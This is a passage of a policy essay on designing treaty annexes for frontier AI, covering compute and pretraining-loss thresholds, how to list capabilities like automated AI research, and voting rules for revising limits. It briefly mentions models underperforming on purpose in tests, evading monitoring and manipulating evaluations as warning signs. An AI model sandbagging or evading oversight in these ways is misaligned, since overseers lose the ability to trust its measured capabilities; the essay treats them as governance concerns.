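A fixed number is the simplest annex entry, and developers can plan around it. But it captures more models every year as training runs grow, and it misses newer models that achieve the same results with less compute. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan how many inspectors to hire.

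Kumar and Manning made narrower forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which the table gives for three of the options.

| Option | Models captured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028 | Captures many older and weaker models |
| Fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 to 148 in total by the end of 2028 | Misses capable models trained efficiently |
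| Relative: within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year, 2025–28 | Nobody outside the companies may know the largest run |
| Indexed: falls by a set factor each year | More each year than a fixed number | Eventually reaches ordinary computing |

A relative threshold is attractive for inspections because it gives regulators a steady workload, but it is a poor basis for a ban. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, and that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company then trains a model with ten times as much compute as that run, the threshold also rises tenfold, and the rule stops covering many models that are no safer than before. The threshold also depends on figures that companies usually keep secret.

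An index suits a ban better because it lowers the threshold automatically unless the parties act to stop it. The index doesn't have to be exact. If the annex lowered the threshold threefold a year when it should have fallen sixfold, the threshold would be 32 times too high after five years, compared with 7,776 times if it had never been lowered.

The threshold can't fall forever. MIRI chose 10²² for monitoring partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A ban threshold that started at 10²⁴ would fall to that level in about four years at the slower rate and in just over two and a half at the faster one. An index could keep a threshold useful for a few years, but after that the parties would have to decide whether to monitor ordinary computing or control something else.

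### What a count of training operations misses

Even a perfectly updated training threshold would measure little of what happens after pretraining. Post-training can add a lot of capability for little compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, made a related argument about inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it, which a training threshold doesn't count. Companies were improving results by having models reason longer before answering, while laws were still based on the assumption that more capable models came from larger pretraining runs.

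The strongest evidence against a high threshold is Anthropic's statement on 4 December 2026 that it had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) wrote that the figure includes post-training and called this bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

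Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law, and it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

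Within about a year, one group of experts advised Europe to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and Anthropic, a leading developer, advised regulators to lower theirs. On this evidence Anthropic has the better case, because most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen outside the automatic presumption of systemic risk if the EU had raised its threshold. The disclosure also suggests that forecasts of how many models will pass 10²⁶ are too high, since McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. It is less relevant to MIRI's ban, which starts a hundred times lower.

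### Limits based on pretraining loss

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by a different measure, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale, and in this example it is 2.

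Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage that appears in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

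A loss limit is attractive for an annex because loss reflects improvements in algorithms. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the training run can fall below a compute threshold, but a loss limit still applies. A loss limit therefore avoids much of the drift problem for pretraining, although not for later stages.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but named three drawbacks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

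OpenAI's own data support this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit at GPT-4's level would have done little to hold back the progress in between.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. The study compared 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 6.9 points a year on an independent index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Those companies might progress faster than that under a cap, because they would have a strong reason to put more effort into post-training.

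Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could very easily make their loss look worse. Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but here they would benefit from a bad score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would need access to training methods and data to find subtler ones.

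The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A treaty that capped only loss could slow AI development but make each new model riskier.

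Comparing companies is easier. Davidmanheim observed that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a word carries a total loss of 1.4, a model that splits it into two tokens scores 0.7 per token, and one that splits it into four scores 0.35. An annex could avoid this by using loss per character on a shared set of texts. Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

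They still supported a loss limit as part of a wider set of rules. Their larger worry, which also applies to a compute threshold, was that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or one company broke it.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would catch much of what loss and compute miss. But a developer can measure them properly only once the model exists, so a treaty that relied on them would give up the early warning that made compute attractive.

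## What would have to be shown to list an AI capability?

A capability entry in a treaty annex would name something an AI system can do, and the treaty's duties would apply to any system that can do it. Companies already set themselves similar thresholds. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It made this judgment "with some uncertainty", whereas a chemist can usually tell with confidence whether a flask contains sarin.

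### How an ability differs from a chemical

Parties argue longest about whether a chemical is harmful enough to list. Once it is listed, a laboratory can usually determine whether a drum contains it, although chlorinated paraffins are a partial exception. For an AI capability, the parties would first have to agree that it belongs in the annex, and somebody would then have to determine whether a particular system has it. These two decisions need different evidence, and the second may well be harder.

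An AI capability is difficult to establish partly because it depends on the tools and effort applied, whereas a nitazene has the same structure whoever analyses it. A model that fails a task in one short attempt may succeed if it can run code, check its work and keep going for a day.

A model can be tested only after it has been trained, so a treaty could restrict its release or its use inside the company based on test results, but any rule preventing its creation would have to be based on forecasts.

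### Existing lists, and what they require for AI research

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a testing guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names six companies with published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their tests typically cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research on their own.

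The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code lists automated AI research as a capability that can give rise to these risks, not as a separate risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for legislation, gives it its own category because it could amplify the other risks.

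US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the magazine Reason. Developers already use AI to write the code that trains new models, so a law that banned "AI that builds better AI" without setting a threshold might cover an ordinary coding assistant.

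The table paraphrases how some of these lists describe AI research. Anthropic's wording comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's policy. The OpenAI and Google entries come from those companies' 2025 frameworks.

| List | What counts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026, first route | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Substitution for staff |
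| Anthropic, second route | Two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part | Overall speed of progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Help per researcher, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Substitution, or speed |
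| Google, February 2025, lower level | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–24 rate | Overall speed of progress |
| Google, higher level | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Substitution for staff |
| EU Code of Practice | The capability to automate AI research and development | No level given |

An entry that sets a number has to specify what the number measures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what it would take to double the overall rate of progress, which comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of two to three times.

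Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and the compute they need to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model the two inputs matter equally, and labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

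The same company could therefore score 2, 3 or 10, depending on whether the annex measures overall progress, algorithms or researchers' output. If the threshold were 5, the company would cross it only if the annex measured researchers' output.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Benchmark tests are the easiest evidence to gather, but they can understate what a system can do because evaluators usually stop a model once it has used a set number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured the length of cyber task, in hours of skilled human work, that leading models have an 80% chance of completing. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, that length rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models when the token limit increases from 2.5 million to 50 million.

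Suppose an annex covered any system with an 80% chance of completing a ten-hour hacking task. The same model would be outside the annex on the small budget and inside it on the large one. Other results from the institute point the same way:

- Models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.
- No model finished a simulated attack that takes an expert roughly 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.
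- For models released over the past year, ability appeared to grow about 60% faster with the larger budget than with the smaller one.

An entry would have to set a test budget or require testers to keep raising it until the score levels off. The second option is better, because a score that has stopped rising is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the ability. On one health benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. But raising the budget could be very expensive for long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work.

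Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the top of the range they can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether models can reproduce published research. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could say only that Claude Mythos Preview worked for "at least" 16 hours, because that was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. Testers must also check whether a model scored low because it refused to answer or underperformed on purpose.

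Uplift trials compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. For example, novices might work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack. Such trials measure something closer to the harm a treaty would be meant to prevent, and Anthropic used two of them when it assessed Mythos Preview. But they are slow and need enough participants to detect an effect. In a trial of AI research, the comparison group would have to work without AI, and a leading company probably has few researchers who still do.

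Expert judgement has a mixed record. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had based partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Outside experts have been wrong too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's later estimate.

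Incident reports can prove that an ability exists outside the laboratory, but they come after the harm, as they did in Salisbury. They are even less useful for automated AI research, because faster progress has no immediate victim. Anthropic told investors in November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. Almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

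### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The best-documented attempt at a finding is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks and interviewed employees about fifteen times. Using Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capability, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

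Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress from 1 to about 1.7. Under Anthropic's policy, AI need only account for a substantial part of a doubling, so an annex that required AI alone to double the rate would be further from applying.

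METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

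The redactions affected an earlier judgement too. In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two but called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

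The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so a treaty body that had to answer yes or no would mostly be deciding which side to favor when the evidence is unclear.

On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator. Zinner reports that the company stated there that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgement on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models.

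Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model dated one day earlier, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a summary that Anthropic had the opportunity to edit, METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

The two statements are compatible, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. To capture the change that Anthropic expects, an annex entry would have to cover a developer's whole research operation, including its unreleased models, rather than single models. The filing leaves out which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when, so outsiders have little basis for checking the forecast.

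### An illustrative listing procedure

The procedure below is an illustration, not a proposal from any government or company. It follows the Stockholm Convention's three steps of screening, risk profile and control assessment, in that order, and adds a fourth for the finding about each developer.

| Step | Question | Standard of proof | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Can assessors measure the ability, is it present or near, and could it cause severe harm across borders? | Reasonable grounds | The party that proposes the entry |
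| Risk profile | Without controls, is the ability likely to contribute to severe harm? | Likely, though missing data alone is no reason to refuse | An expert panel; developers must supply data that only they hold |
| Control assessment | Which duties would reduce the risk, and at what cost? | The stricter the duty, the stronger the evidence | Whoever asks for the duty |
| Finding | Does this developer's system or research operation have the ability? | Reasonable grounds for reporting duties; more likely than not for limits on use | Assessors, who must test until scores level off |

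Suppose a party proposes this entry: "the use of AI in a developer's research such that its models improve at least twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with AI responsible for at least half of the increase".

The entry would probably pass screening. METR has shown that assessors can roughly estimate the speed-up, and the estimate is close to two. Developers sell access to their models across borders, so faster progress in one country affects others. There is also a plausible route to harm, since Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI takes over more of its research. The entry would first need to add an industry-wide baseline, because a company founded in 2026 has no earlier pace to compare with.

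The risk profile would be harder. The evidence that research would get faster is fairly good, but the claim that this would lead to severe harm rests mostly on argument. Supporters could say that dangerous abilities would arrive before anyone had built safeguards, and Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very rapidly. Opponents could cite METR's own view that the risk from the July models was low, and could say that faster research would produce better defences. The panel could probably recommend a listing, but only by relying on the rule that missing data is no reason to refuse.

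A recommendation that rests so heavily on argument would justify only light duties at the third step. Developers could be required to report their pace every three months, using a common method, and to keep records of what their AI systems do in research. Anthropic already plans to record critical AI development activity. Its policy also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. A treaty duty could remove that obstacle by binding its competitors too. Mowshowitz, who thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, would presumably consider reporting duties far too weak.

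METR's estimate of 1.9 and Anthropic's own determination would give reasonable grounds for the finding, so Anthropic would have to report. Limits on use would require the assessors to conclude that a doubling was more likely than not, which the public evidence does not quite establish.

Assessors would see all the evidence, including confidential data, on the developer's premises. They would publish their conclusions and note which ones depend on withheld data. A second team from another country would repeat the main calculation. Developers could object to publication but not to access. If a developer refused access, the panel could assume that the missing evidence supported the finding.

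Anthropic's reason for its redactions deserves some weight, because publishing the methods behind a speed-up could spread it to other companies. But someone has to check that each redaction is necessary. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave internal evidence out of its February report. Under a treaty, the second team could make that check. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. A treaty body would have subpoena power only if the parties granted it.

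The entry would lapse after two years unless the panel repeated the risk profile with new measurements. The panel could recommend removal sooner if safeguards had become adequate for the capability, or if so many people had it that controls no longer had any effect. A developer's duties would end once its pace had stayed below 1.5 times the baseline for a year. Setting this threshold below the one for entry would stop a company near the entry level from moving in and out of these duties every few months.

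### How much doubt should the parties accept?

The main argument for precaution is that AI may advance a long way before a listing takes effect. If progress has doubled in speed and a listing takes 20 months, developers make as much progress in that time as they used to make in 40. Waiting for firm evidence adds to the delay, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished. In its filing, Anthropic described its own evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

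Opponents of listing on weak evidence can point out that one of METR's alternative analyses gave a speed-up of only 1.1. The assessment also covers well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not carry over to research whose answers are hard to check. Forecasts are even weaker evidence, since a developer cannot disprove a prediction about models that don't exist yet. A share prospectus is also poor evidence, because companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every risk and claims of rapid progress may help to sell the shares.

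The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Anthropic gave METR access and announced that it had met a threshold when doing so triggered no treaty duties. If the same announcement brought inspectors and limits on use, the next company would have a good reason to arrive at a figure just below the threshold, such as 1.9, and withhold its forecasts. A treaty could reduce this problem by having assessors measure every large developer on a fixed schedule, whatever the developer says about itself. A forecast like Anthropic's could then bring the next measurement forward, but it would not be enough to trigger restrictions.

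## Who should decide changes to an AI annex, and by what vote?

Under MIRI's draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, the United States and China decide every lasting change to the limits on AI training, and either can block one. Most of the treaties on chemicals, species and whales instead give every party a vote and let a large majority outvote a few opponents. Neither approach suits AI well, because a veto can block a needed change to a limit, and a majority can adopt a limit that a leading AI state then ignores.

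### How MIRI's draft would change a limit

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets up a Coalition Technical Body whose Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions, including the training thresholds. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, oversees the body. An ordinary change stands unless a Council member vetoes it. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so developers could not be sure when a new threshold was final.

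If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The same power covers the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research.

The paper discusses the risk of sudden discoveries, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After another discovery of that size, the Director-General could lower the ban threshold from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP the same day. If either government refused to approve the change, the threshold would return to 10²⁴ FLOP on day 31.

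A Council member's silence therefore lets an ordinary change stand but makes an emergency change lapse, so the most urgent changes are the easiest to lose. It is also unclear whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on day 31, or whether a member could veto it sooner.

Parties outside the Council have very little say. The Council can amend even the main text by itself. It must consider other parties' suggestions but need not adopt them, and it may invite some of those parties to its discussions, without a vote. A party that dislikes a change can leave on 12 months' notice, but it must hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips. The 1961 drug convention at least lets a party without a seat on the commission ask for a review.

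The Council could grow, and each new member would bring another veto. Scher and colleagues expect governments to negotiate over seats, while MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the two countries.

### The September 2025 version

Two months earlier, MIRI had proposed a more conventional treaty body in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The proposed Council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. Members would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote.

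A simple majority of those voting could change a training threshold. That meant eight votes if all 15 members took part, or six if only the required minimum of ten did, so the United States and China could both be outvoted. An exemption for a particular activity, such as medical technology, needed two thirds of the Council, so exempting one activity would have taken more votes than raising the threshold for everyone.

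Changes to the main text were much harder. *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It required every party to accept an amendment. An amendment recommended by the Council passed unless a party rejected it within 90 days. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention the conference can outvote an objector, but in MIRI's version one rejection seems to be enough to defeat the amendment. The 90-day rule did not apply to definitions, so parties outside the Council could not have used it to stop a new threshold.

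MIRI's move to a two-country veto was probably realistic, since neither the United States nor China seems likely to let ten elected governments set a limit on its leading companies. But the November version cannot produce a decision when the two countries disagree, as the September version could.

### One change under seven rules

Suppose an AI treaty has 150 parties, and one proposes lowering the training threshold. The vote is 120 in favour and 15 against, with 15 abstentions. One of the opponents is a leading AI state. Excluding abstentions, 89% of the votes (120 of 135) are in favour.

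| Rule | What the change needs | Result | Is the leading AI state bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam Convention | No objection | Fails | No |
| Stockholm Convention | 102 of 135 votes | Passes | Not if it opts out within a year |
| CITES | 90 of 135 votes | Passes | Not if it enters a reservation within 90 days |
| Whaling convention | 102 of 135 votes | Passes | Not if it objects in time |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 of 135 votes | Passes | Yes |
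| MIRI, September 2025 | A majority of the 15-member Council | Depends on the Council, since the 150 parties do not vote | Yes, if the change passes |
| MIRI, November 2025 | No veto by a Council member | Fails if the opponent sits on the Council; otherwise can pass | Yes, if the change passes |

The size of the majority makes no difference under the Rotterdam rule or MIRI's current one. A change would fail by 149 votes to 1 if China cast the one vote against it. But if the United States and China agreed on a change, it would pass even if the other 148 parties opposed it.

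Only the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule lets the parties as a whole adopt the change and bind the party that opposes it. That party could still leave, since the convention allows withdrawal on 90 days' notice. It might well do so if it thought the new threshold would make it lose the lead in AI.

### When one country stays out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they suggest that a limit that left out one of the leading countries would delay AI development only briefly.

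How much an opt-out matters depends on the danger. Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium affects only the whales that Norwegian crews kill. If MIRI is right that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, an annex that lets a leading AI state opt out is close to useless. Partial coverage would still reduce the harm from dangers such as AI-assisted hacking. A treaty could therefore allow opt-outs from reporting duties but not from bans.

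An AI developer also depends on other countries more than a trawler does. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The parties could treat an objector as a non-member for trade in chips, as CITES does for trade in a species. That would put pressure on a country that imports its chips, but less on the United States, where Nvidia is based, or on any country that already has a large stock.

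The parties could also weight votes by computing capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading AI state in the example holds 40% of the parties' AI chips, the 120 supporters hold 50%, and the other opponents and the abstainers hold 5% each. Weighted by chips, only 53% of the votes cast are in favour, so the change fails under a two-thirds rule. Any state would have a veto for as long as it held more than a third of the chips. But the rule would also reward governments for building up the chips that the treaty is meant to control.

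### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the limits they propose from short-term pressure to relax them. Under consensus, a single member can stop the Council from formally raising a threshold. But a fixed compute threshold gets looser in practice as training becomes more efficient, so a government that wants weaker controls may only need to block updates.

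The parties could instead require a simple majority to tighten a limit and a three-quarters majority to loosen it. Some rules already tend to favor tightening. CITES parties must monitor a species for years before they can remove it from the lists completely, and MIRI's emergency power would mostly serve to tighten limits.

A Council of two cannot use different majorities for different decisions, because any majority needs both votes. The rules can only vary what happens when the two governments disagree. For example, a stricter limit could stand unless both governments rejected it, while a looser one would need both to approve. Either government could then keep a stricter limit in place, though it would have to obey that limit too. It might still do so to gain an advantage, since a cap on training most restricts the country with the most chips.

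The main objection is that limits would only ever get stricter. A government that expects a mistaken limit to be permanent will fight the first entry hard, as exporters do under CITES. Safe and useful systems could stay banned for years. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose, including a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved problems for years, but they leave the exact conditions open to debate. Expiry dates would probably help more. A limit that passed by a narrow majority could lapse after a year or two unless a larger majority confirmed it.

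### What happens when nobody decides

MIRI's September version let a developer start a monitored training run if the agency had not replied within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period without limit. The November version requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run in writing before it starts. The newer rule is safer if the main danger is an unexamined model, but it also lets either government delay the other's companies one training run at a time.

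Letting emergency changes lapse after thirty days makes sense if most alarms are false, but it works badly when an alarm is real, because the country whose company made the discovery has the most to gain from refusing approval. An emergency limit could instead stay in force until an independent panel found that the risk had passed. The panel on Ecuador's mackerel quota reported 69 days after the objection, so an AI panel might need about 90 days. AI evidence could take longer to assess, particularly if a company withheld some of it.

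Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that governments settle their response before an emergency. They would agree on early warning signs and on which development steps would slow or pause if those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, or increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations.

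Governments may find a trigger easier to accept before they know whose companies it will stop. But someone has to decide that a warning sign has appeared, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this can be a close call. If a Council member could veto the finding, governments would deadlock over the evidence instead of the limit. The trigger would probably work only if assessors made the finding and no single government could overrule them.

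### What the 2026 proposals say about revising limits

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the scenario's authors want a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

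In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem with this, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and they eventually agree to a ban. More generally, a practice ends up banned everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

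Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's AI computing, but only by losing its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that this is not a decision procedure. The critic thinks governments would want to know before signing how they would settle disputes without going that far. The critic also doubts that the lack of a procedure is an oversight, because any rule the United States would accept would tend to be unacceptable to China.

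One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design, but that even a loose arrangement would be better than none. The critic is probably right that the gap would make governments reluctant to sign. But MIRI's more formal rules don't remove the problem either. If the United States and China disagree, the change fails, and their leaders have to bargain by phone, much as they do in the scenario.

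*Plan A* includes a limit that changes without a vote. Participating countries would limit growth in their production of robots and AI computing to fourfold a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong. The parties would still have to agree on a starting point, and the reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A cap per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a cap based on current numbers.

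*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, proposes rules for the United States alone. It suggests that companies use AI models for AI research only if the models finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The cutoff date moves forward every day without a new decision. But if progress speeds up, the permitted models also improve faster, so the rule delays an acceleration without capping it.

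As an alternative to that limit, they suggest requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to serving customers, for example 70%, and another to openly published safety work, for example 25%. The government would adjust these minimums as it measured what the models could do. A single government can do this alone, but treaty parties would first have to agree on whose measurements to use.

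*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper from late November, examines how each country could check that the other was keeping its commitments. Its abstract describes three approaches to verification but does not mention how the two countries would revise a limit. Revision affects verification because inspectors have to know which limit is in force, and under an emergency power like MIRI's the limit could change from one month to the next.
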